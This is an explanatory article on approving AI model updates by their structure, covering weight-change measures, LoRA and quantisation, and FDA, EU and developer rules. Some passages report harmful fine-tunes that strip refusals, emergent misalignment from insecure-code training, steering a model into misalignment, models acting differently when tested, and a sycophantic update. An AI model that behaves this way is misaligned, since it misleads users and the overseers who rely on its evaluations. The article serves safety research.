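# Approving AI model updates by their structure instead of by testing their behaviour

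## What does it mean to approve an AI update by its structure?

An AI update is any change that turns one version of a model into another. Approving an update by its structure means deciding whether the new version may replace the old one based on the change itself. The decision depends on how large the change is, which parts of the model it alters, how far the new version's outputs drift from the old version's, and what data and parent models went into it. The usual method is a behavioural test, in which testers run the new version on a set of inputs and judge what it does. The models are mostly large language models, the kind behind chat assistants. Their alignment is the degree to which their behaviour meets a standard that someone has set, such as refusing to help with crimes.

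Developers have practical reasons to want a structural rule. A safety evaluation applies only to the version tested, and repeating it in full for every update is often impractical. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can take too much computing power or time, or that the original data may no longer be available. Skipping the evaluation is risky because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found this.

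Tests also miss problems because testers can try only a tiny share of the prompts users might type, and some models recognise tests and behave differently in them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues for monitoring a model's internal mechanisms instead, because researchers who knew which internal features produce refusal could check those few features after every batch of updates and might see damage before any test prompt exposed it. The essay acknowledges that mature tools for this do not exist. It also proposes "drift bounds", under which a model that moved too far from its evaluated state would have to be evaluated again.

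### What goes into an update and what comes out

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that the model uses in this calculation. Most of the weights are arranged in matrices. If θ stands for all the weights of the old model and θ′ for those of the new one, the weight difference is Δθ = θ′ − θ. For a single matrix W, the difference is ΔW.

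A full fine-tune trains an existing model on a dataset of examples and can change any of its weights, while leaving its architecture the same. The change in weights, Δθ, therefore has as many entries as the model has weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that every saved version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, takes up 350 gigabytes.

Hu and colleagues devised the LoRA adapter to avoid that expense. The trainer freezes a chosen matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, and learns two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The new matrix is W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BA. The number r, called the rank, is small. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights, while its adapter at rank 4 has 98,304. By adapting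 only two kinds of matrix at that rank, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions of GPT-3 then fit in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, which partly explains why people now produce new versions faster than they can test them.

A small update file can have a large effect. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that, in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. It also reports that rank 1 was enough for reinforcement learning, where the trainer rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million parameters.

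A merge combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging, into one model of the same size, and it needs no training data. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) generalises the idea. Subtracting a pre-trained model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version gives a "task vector" τ, which an engineer can scale and add to another model of the same architecture (θ + λτ), or subtract in the hope of removing what the fine-tuning taught. Merging works best among models fine-tuned from the same starting model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that such models stay close together in weight space and their internal units keep corresponding roles, so averaging combines weights that serve similar functions.

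Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs on a set of prompts. If the two models differ in width or number of layers, an approver cannot subtract one's weights from the other's, so Δθ does not exist. An approver who wants to avoid running the student then has only the record of how it was made.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so Δθ is the rounding error. A 4-bit copy stores each weight as one of sixteen values and is about a quarter of the original's size. Kaya (2026) notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat models on phones and laptops are usually such copies, that third parties often make them with a single command, and that people usually check only their capability afterwards.

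### The rule and its two errors

A structural approval rule is a function that takes the old model, the change and the change's record of origin, and returns either "approve" or "refuse". The record of origin includes the training data, the parent models and the settings. Refusal need not be final, because a refused update can be sent to a full behavioural test.

The record is useful only if it describes the files that are actually running. During the evaluation in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), an automatic migration of model files changed the weights behind two arms of the experiment partway through a run, without any action by an operator. The paper's remedy is to record the model's origin with every response and exclude runs in which that origin changed or was missing.

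The rule is meant to predict retained alignment, which means that the updated model still meets the behavioural standard its predecessor met. Because this definition is relative to the predecessor, a flaw that was already there passes any check on the change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues show why in their formal version. They score a model's failures with a function φ, where lower is better, and ask for a guarantee that the score stays at or below a limit δ whatever data the update uses. That includes an empty dataset, which changes nothing, so the guarantee can exist only if the old model already met the limit. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, fulfilled 45% of the jailbreak prompts (requests disguised to get past a model's refusals) in Kaya's held-out test before compression, and an exact copy would also fulfil 45%.

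The rule can make two kinds of error: approving a harmful update (a false approval) or refusing a harmless one (a needless refusal). A rule could avoid all false approvals by refusing every update, or all needless refusals by approving every update, so judging a rule requires both error rates. The number of each error also depends on how common harmful updates are. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and that a rule errs on a tenth of each group. It approves 2 harmful updates, catches 18, and refuses 98 harmless ones. If refusal means a full test, the developer runs 98 tests that it could have skipped. The 2 falsely approved updates reach users, which is normally worse.

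Both errors turn up in work on quantisation. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine compressed versions, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. An internal measurement did little better than the quality score, which is not a structural property. The refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusing, was nearly unchanged (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical) in every compressed version examined, dangerous or not, so approving versions on that similarity would have produced false approvals.

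Kaya's results show how an approval rule can reject updates needlessly. When the first words of a compliant reply were supplied, 8-bit copies of three small chat models reproduced only 7% to 35% of the originals' replies token for token, and a judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. The verdicts changed in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful replies stayed about the same. A rule that rejected every update that altered outputs would have rejected all three copies.

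### How much of the model a check has to run

One can order the possible checks by how much of the model they need to run.

Some structural checks need only files. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) looks for traces of an adapter's training objective in ΔW by breaking the matrix into its strongest components. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) reconstructs four adapters for the 14-billion-weight model Qwen3-14B from logged files, then admits or refuses each based on whether its chain of origin is still valid under the current policy. The paper does not claim that adapters with a valid chain of origin are more accurate.

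Other checks feed the model prompts and read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, instead of its reply. Messenger (2026) observed in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that safety training leaves a measurable geometric pattern in the activations, and built a tool that checks whether the pattern has disappeared. The tool catches only some modifications. Its first-stage check missed an "uncensored" variant of Llama-3.1-8B whose behaviour had changed but whose pattern was intact.

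Further along, a check can compare output probabilities. The standard measure is the KL divergence. For an input x, with old probabilities p₀ and new probabilities p₁ over the possible next tokens y, it is

KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(y|x) · log( p₀(y|x) / p₁(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over y, and the checker averages the result over a chosen set of inputs. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. Suppose the old model, faced with a harmful request, is equally likely to begin with "Sorry" or "Sure". If the new model begins with "Sorry" 80% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.22. If it begins with "Sure" 80% of the time, the divergence is again about 0.22. The measure registers how far the probabilities moved and is blind to whether the model became safer.

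Only a behavioural test, at the far end of the order, involves judging the model's answers. Checks on activations and output probabilities also run the model, but they count as structural because nobody judges its behaviour. Like behavioural tests, they have the weakness that their results hold only for the inputs the checker chose. A check on weights doesn't depend on chosen inputs, but it is furthest from the behaviour that people care about.

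### What an update can leave unchanged

Software engineers already approve some changes without testing them. They rely on an invariant, a property that a given kind of change cannot alter. A familiar example is refactoring, which Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, defines as a change to a program's internal structure that preserves its observable behaviour. For instance, a programmer might have a function that adds up a list of numbers and prints the total. If she moves the adding into a new function and has the old one call it, the program still prints the same total for every possible list.

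Ordinarily the programmer would run tests to confirm this, but tests cover only the lists that someone thought to try. Britton, Pak and Potanin built a tool that makes this kind of change in the programming language Rust (*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust*, 2026). For a limited part of the language, the tool also generates a machine-checked proof that the old and new code are equivalent. With such a proof, a reviewer can approve the change without running the program.

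Neural networks have a few exact invariants. Song and Zheng describe how reordering the units within a layer, and adjusting the matrices on either side to match, leaves the network computing exactly the same function. Δθ can therefore be large even when behaviour doesn't change. Lossless compression also preserves behaviour exactly. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, noticed that the standard 16-bit format uses 8 bits of each weight for its exponent, which sets its scale, although exponents in practice carry about 2.6 bits of information. By giving common exponents shorter codes, they made models about 30% smaller with outputs identical to the last bit.

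These changes are exact because they are not meant to teach the model anything. A fine-tune is meant to teach it something, so it has to alter the function the model computes. Training also adjusts weights that the model uses for many unrelated inputs, so there is no equivalent of moving one block of code and leaving the rest alone. For most updates, then, the best hope is a weaker invariant that allows some change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a region of weight space around the old model in which all weights provably meet the chosen standard, but their bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider.

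So it is important to know which claim a check supports. The strongest claim is that nothing changed, and comparing the two weight files shows whether it is true. Outputs are a poor guide, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers grouping users' requests into batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In Usama and Qadir's *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), regrouping the inputs to unchanged models changed just under 1% of multiple-choice decisions and the substance of 11% to 21% of open-ended chat replies. A useful update has to change the model, so it cannot meet the "nothing changed" standard.

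A structural rule can at best support the claim that nothing relevant changed, and someone must say beforehand what is relevant. Usama and Qadir have the developer declare, before training, the region of inputs that the update should affect. They then count how often the model's decisions change outside it. A medical fine-tune of the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. Accuracy on everything else rose by 1.1 points, so a check of average accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Their statistical test caps the probability of certifying an update that exceeds the agreed limit on outside changes. It does not cap the probability of approving a harmful update, because an update could alter only one outside decision in a thousand and that change could be dangerous, or the harm could lie inside the declared region.

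Deciding whether the change is good is a separate matter that requires judging the answers. Usama and Qadir count even an improvement as a violation if it falls outside the declared region. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

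## What do existing rules accept in place of a full re-test?

Some rules in software engineering, medical device regulation and, since 2025, European regulation of AI models already let people skip part of a re-test. Depending on the rule, the substitute may be a record of which code each test uses, a plan agreed in advance, a comparison with an older model, or the amount of computation used to make the change.

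### Rerunning only the tests that a change can reach

A large program can have thousands of automated tests, and running all of them after every edit is slow. Regression test selection means rerunning only the tests whose results the edit could have altered. (A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work.)

While each test t runs, a tool records its dependencies, dep(t), which are the functions the program executes. When a programmer later changes a set of functions C, the tool selects every test for which dep(t) and C overlap. For example, if an online shop has 1,000 tests and 40 of them run the function that calculates sales tax, the tool reruns only those 40 after an edit to that function. The other 960 would execute the same instructions on the same inputs as last time, so they must give the same results.

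That "must" holds only if the program is deterministic, its surroundings (the operating system, the database, the settings) stay fixed, and the record is complete. For example, if a test reads the tax rate from a file that the tool doesn't track, the tool will miss an edit to that file. When the conditions hold, engineers can skip tests on structural grounds without missing anything those tests would have found.

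The method doesn't reduce testing for a neural network. In an ordinary language model, nearly every weight takes part in calculating every token, with small exceptions such as the stored vectors for tokens that don't occur in the text. If the weights play the role of functions, dep(t) is almost the whole model for every test, so any fine-tune overlaps with it and the tool selects the entire test suite.

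Selecting tests this way saves little even for models with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Suppose a layer uses 8 of its 256 experts for each token, choosing evenly and independently, and an update alters one expert. The chance that a token doesn't use that expert is 248/256, or about 97%. The chance that no token in a 200-token conversation uses it is (248/256)²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so the tool would still select almost every test. Real models choose less evenly, so the saving could be larger for a rarely used expert.

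Dependency analysis does work at the level of files. If a server loads a LoRA adapter only for one customer's requests, everyone else's requests still run on the old weights, so their tests don't need to be rerun.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that are only software. A manufacturer must normally make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for makers of AI devices, who expect to retrain them. To reduce it, the FDA can review a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and later changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces this approach from a 2019 proposal to a 2022 law.

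The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact. It also covers labelling and when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

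The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance describes the same three parts in detail. The manufacturer should keep the list of modifications short and specific and link each one to a test. The protocol sets the pass marks in advance and keeps test data separate from training data. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the software detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer updates the label, informs users and releases the model. If the change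 itself makes the model fail, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the model.

In a variant of this example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the change needs a new submission. Usama and Qadir's check on language models is equally strict about improvements outside the declared region.

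A change has to follow the agreed method as well as be on the list. In another example, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model for a patient group named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one agreed. That difference alone requires a new submission.

The plan lets the manufacturer skip a regulatory review, but the manufacturer still has to test every new version to find out whether the device works. Only the check that a change is on the list is structural, because a reviewer can do it from documents. For the testing, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original guards against gradual decline. If each update could lose one percentage point of sensitivity relative to its predecessor, the device could lose five points over five updates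 and still pass every comparison with the previous version.

It is unclear how well the approach would work for chat models. A patient monitor has a narrow task with right and wrong answers, so its maker can write the pass mark in advance. The Congressional Research Service counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, and none of them appears to be generative. Even among makers of narrow devices, most were not using such plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The article reports on a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*, which covered 2023 to 2025.

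### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Appendix 2 of the code's safety part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is the closest thing in current AI rules to approval by comparison. It allows a provider to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model" and then skip some of the usual duties. The comparison is between single versions, so it can apply to an update. Providers make it separately for each risk, and must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

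A reference model must normally have completed the Code's full risk assessment. The provider must have judged the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The provider must also have good knowledge of the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes that providers have this knowledge of their own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking that the risks are unacceptable.

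Models on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 don't need to have completed the assessment. This is a weak point because a provider can compare a new version with a model that was never assessed, and a flaw that both share will not show up as a difference.

The new version has to meet three conditions:

- After identifying the risks afresh, the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
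- On light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, the new version scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has materially risen.

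The provider must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference.

The benchmarks are the only measurement on this list. They measure what a model can do and need not test whether it still refuses harmful requests. In some of Kadadekar's small compressed models, refusals fell sharply while text quality held up. A large model that changed in the same way could satisfy the benchmark condition, and the drop in refusals would count against it only once the provider knew about it.

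Most updates that customers want would also have trouble qualifying, because a version that scores clearly higher than its predecessor fails the benchmark condition. The status is better suited to compressed copies, smaller distilled models and minor corrections.

The exemptions are fairly modest. A provider normally has to bring in independent outside evaluators before release, give outside evaluators free access to the model afterwards, and send the AI Office an updated report every six months for its most capable models. For a similarly safe model, the provider is exempt from the first two duties, and also from the six-monthly report if the model qualifies for every identified risk. The provider must still justify the comparison in writing and run its own evaluations, which might well catch a drop in refusals that the light benchmarks missed.

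If the reference later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete everything it skipped. During that time, the updated model can stay on the market based on a comparison that is no longer valid, unless the provider's other duties, such as acting on unacceptable risks, require an earlier response.

Appendix 2 also has no explicit equivalent of the FDA's double comparison. If a version that qualified by comparison later became a reference, the minor increases tolerated at each step could add up.

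An earlier draft of the Code used a different concept, "safely derived models". *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* (an article presenting research by The Future Society, a non-profit organisation) explains that this concept mainly concerned models made from other models by distillation and similar techniques. The draft therefore took account of a model's parentage, which a reviewer can check from records. In the final text, the reference can be any model that the provider knows well enough, whether or not the new model descends from it, so the Code relies less on structure than the draft did.

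### When the EU Code requires a new assessment

Before releasing a model, a provider writes a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Measure 7.6 of the Code requires the provider to revise this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Examples include material changes in capabilities or tendencies through further training, access to additional tools, more computation for each answer, and serious incidents. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the revision, the provider must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change.

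For a full assessment, a provider can reuse any part of an earlier one that is "still appropriate". This resembles regression test selection without the dependency record, because the Code has no procedure for working out which earlier results are still valid after an update. Reuse could save a lot of time, since the Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

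Measure 1.2 adds lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points the provider defines by, for example, time, training compute (the amount of computation spent on training) or user access. These quantities are largely structural. An approval rule would use them to exempt some updates from testing, but Measure 1.2 uses them only to decide when to test, so even a very small amount of additional training doesn't excuse a provider from testing.

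### How much computation makes a new model

Many updates come from people who did not build the original model. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when such a "downstream modifier" takes on a provider's legal duties. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute is an indication of such a change.

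If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how many arithmetic operations were used to train the original model, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

The test applies only to changes made by someone other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything the original provider does to its model after the main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. The provider's duties continue. The same fine-tune can therefore lead to a new risk assessment if the original provider makes it, but to no duties if a customer does.

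The guidelines explain why the threshold is relative. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights N multiplied by the number of training examples D:

C ≈ k · N · D,

where k is a constant. A full fine-tune keeps N the same, so the ratio of the two amounts of compute is about D_new/D_old. The rule is in effect a limit on data. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, an outsider would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to cross the line.

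Harmful fine-tunes need far less training than the threshold. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. If each example has 200 tokens and training passes over them five times, that makes 10,000 tokens. The threshold in the 15-trillion-token case is 500 million times higher. As a rule for approving updates, it would let through nearly every published harmful fine-tune, including small adapters that change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of their training data.

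The European Commission did not design the threshold for that purpose. It determines who has to keep documents and, for the most capable models, who has to assess risks. The argument for it is that a modification that large has probably used a lot of data, changed the model noticeably and created risks that the original provider could not foresee. This seems sound for modifications above the threshold, but it does not show that the original provider can foresee the effects of every modification below it.

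The guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and call it "primarily forward-looking". The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit because most people who fine-tune models will have no provider's duties, and the rest will have to document only their own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, interprets the one-third figure as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. On that reading, a tiny fine-tune that greatly raised systemic risk could still count as a significant change, but only if someone detected the increase in risk.

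### What California and the developers count as a major change

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) leaves more to the developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies get the means to check their claims. According to the report, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

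As enacted, SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical test for substantial modification. Instead, each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough. The law does set a compute threshold for which models it covers. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

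Developers' own frameworks had triggers of this kind before the law did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive it. A model met this standard if its gain in automated tests was equivalent to at least four times as much "effective compute" (a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation), or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. In August 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.1, a modest revision of Claude Opus 4, met neither condition, and ran a smaller set of tests.

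Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, similarly aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates and distilled models only if they brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

Companies revise these documents often, so the form of the triggers is more instructive than the particular figures. All three were about capability. An update that made a model more willing to help with crimes but no more capable would not have met the capability conditions, though the passage of time might have triggered a re-test. Detecting an unexpected gain in capability also requires at least some testing, so in practice developers used a brief test to decide whether to run a more extensive one. Only the elapsed-time trigger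 required no testing.

### What developers actually change

The Future Society's researchers reviewed 143 changelogs, the public notes in which developers describe their updates, to see what such rules would have to deal with. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published the notes between October 2023 and January 2025, about nine a month. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and linked each type to the sources of systemic risk listed in the AI Act and the Code of Practice.

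According to *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk, for example by adding features, increasing capabilities or widening deployment. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

These figures show how many updates were of a kind that could raise risk, but not how many did. They also depend on what developers chose to publish. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers probably counted something other than changelogs, such as the separate changes within them.

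The researchers also found that updated models' accuracy had risen since their initial releases by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. A rule that compares each update only with the previous one could miss much of a gain that builds up over successive updates.

The article proposes three levels of scrutiny for updates. Updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms would need a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools could have a simplified assessment or none. The proposal would encourage developers to release safety improvements.

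This is a structural rule because a reviewer can sort an update by type without judging the model's answers. Sorting by type can catch changes that a check on the weights would miss. The article's examples of updates that need full assessment include Mistral adding web search to its chat assistant and Google DeepMind launching the Gemini app on iPhones. Neither requires changing the model's weights, so Δθ could be zero while the model gains new tools or millions of new users.

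The weakness is the category of minor improvements. A developer might in good faith have used it for an update that turned out like the GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it had made the model sycophantic. The article acknowledges that it is hard to define and measure changes in a way that keeps large jumps in capability from being classed as minor.

### Which rules are structural and which are tests in disguise

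| Rule | What decides | What people can skip | What testing remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression test selection | Which code each test runs | Tests that the change cannot reach | All tests that it can reach |
| FDA change control plan | Whether the change and method match an approved plan | A new submission to the FDA | Performance tests with preset pass marks |
| EU "similarly safe or safer" status | Light benchmarks, foreseen risks and known differences | Outside evaluators and some reports | The benchmarks and the provider's own evaluations |
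| EU one-third threshold | Compute spent on the modification | A provider's duties for the modifier | None under the threshold itself |
| Anthropic's 2024 trigger | Automated test scores or six months of accumulated improvements | A comprehensive assessment | Preliminary tests |
| The Future Society's proposal | The type of update | Some or all of the assessment for minor updates | A full assessment for major updates |

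The EU's "similarly safe or safer" status and the developers' capability triggers both depend on benchmark scores, so they are largely still tests. The FDA's plan combines a structural condition with an explicit requirement to test. Only regression test selection, the compute threshold and The Future Society's exemption for minor updates would excuse people from testing, or from the duty to test, on structural grounds alone.

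Of those three, only regression test selection has a strong justification, because an engineer who skips a test knows why its result cannot have changed. Compute and the type of update are at best correlated with a change in behaviour, and the ten-example fine-tune shows how weak the correlation with compute can be. Two updates that used the same compute can move the weights by different amounts and in different directions.

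## Do the size and shape of a weight change show whether behaviour has shifted?

The simplest checks on an update measure the weight difference itself. Their value to an approver depends on how closely the measurements follow behaviour.

### Four measures of a weight change

For example, a matrix of four weights might have rows (0.50, 0.20) and (−0.10, 0.40) before an update, and (0.53, 0.20) and (−0.06, 0.45) after it. The difference, ΔW, has rows (0.03, 0) and (0.04, 0.05).

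| Measure | Formula | Value for this ΔW |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | ‖ΔW‖_F = √(sum of the squared entries) | √0.0050 ≈ 0.071 |
| Largest singular value | σ₁ = the greatest length of ΔW·x over inputs x of length 1 | ≈ 0.067 |
| Rank | The number of non-zero singular values | 2 |
| Fraction of weights changed | Non-zero entries ÷ all entries | 3/4 |

The Frobenius norm of a weight change is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the old and new matrices, with each weight as a coordinate. For a whole model, it is the square root of the sum of the squared norms for all the matrices.

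Singular values come from a decomposition that writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of one pattern, v, is in the layer's input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern, u, to the output. The singular value σ is the piece's strength. In the example, the strengths are 0.067 and 0.022, so the rank is 2, but one piece is about three times as strong as the other. The "stable rank", ‖ΔW‖_F² / σ₁², reflects this imbalance and is 1.11 here.

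A low-rank weight change is not the same as a change to few weights. Adding 0.01 to every weight in a matrix changes 100% of them, yet the change has rank 1. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, altering every diagonal entry and nothing else changes only 0.1% of the weights, but the change has rank 1,000.

Measuring the size of a LoRA adapter's weight change also requires a scaling factor, because in practice ΔW = (α/r)·BA, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a setting the trainer chooses. Some of the rank-1 experiments described below used α = 256, so measuring BA alone would underestimate those changes by a factor of 256.

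### Large movements that change nothing

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how far the harmless reordering that Song and Zheng describe can move the weights. Let the network's output for an input x be

y = 3·ReLU(x) + 1·ReLU(−2x),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. An input of 2 gives 6, and an input of −1 gives 2. The network's four weights are 1 and −2 going into the hidden units, and 3 and 1 coming out.

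Swapping the two units makes the weights −2 and 1 going in, and 1 and 3 coming out. Every output stays the same, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. But all four weights have changed, and the distance between the old and new weights is √26, or about 5.1. That is more than the length of the original weight vector, which is about 3.9.

Rescaling can move the weights even further. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes 3·ReLU(x) to 0.3·ReLU(10x). The two expressions are equal for every x, but the weights have moved by 9.4. With a large enough factor, they can move any distance without changing the output.

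Rescaling also changes the measured size of an update. In the original network, changing the outgoing weight from 3 to 0 removes the response to positive inputs, a distance of 3. In the rescaled network, which computes the same function, removing that response takes a change from 0.3 to 0, a distance of only 0.3. The same distance limit can therefore allow different changes in behaviour in different models. Comparing outputs avoids this problem because rescaling does not affect them.

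Most current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, but reordering their neurons still leaves behaviour unchanged. A form of rescaling also works in models such as Llama and Qwen, whose layers multiply two signals together. Scaling up the weights that produce one of the signals can be offset by scaling down the weights that receive the product.

This causes little trouble for most updates, because units keep their places when one version is trained from the other. The problem arises when someone compares separately trained models or has deliberately rearranged a model, perhaps to disguise its origin. A large distance between the weights could then lead to a needless refusal.

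False approvals are the greater danger, and they come from small changes with large effects.

### Broad misbehaviour from very small updates

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in the answers had undisclosed security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave hateful or menacing answers to questions unrelated to programming. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the same insecure code was framed as educational.

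After this training, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to a set of test questions were misaligned, as were 4.7% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model trained with a rank-32 adapter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports these figures and describes later work that produced the effect with a smaller update. Anna Soligo and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter, the lowest possible rank, on the 14-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also extracted a single direction from the misaligned model's activations, and adding it to the original model steered that model towards misalignment without any training.

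Edward Turner and colleagues, who also used a rank-1 adapter, had reported that its weights turned sharply at about the time misbehaviour appeared. If that were reliable, a developer could watch for the turn. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the same 14-billion-weight model, using risky financial advice as training data. Their models also became misaligned, but the one sharp turn they saw, about 200 steps into the first phase of training, did not coincide with misbehaviour. It also did not recur when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again. The weights swung back and forth whether the model's behaviour was getting better or worse.

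Rao and colleagues also ran a standard jailbreak benchmark and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions, so an updated model could have it and still refuse harmful requests.

Drake and Eberstadt provide the most direct evidence on rank. They trained adapters of four ranks for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code, then collected 800 answers from each to eight open-ended questions. A second language model judged 10.4% of the answers to be both coherent and misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which had no limit on rank, gave about 0.3%, although it moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did.

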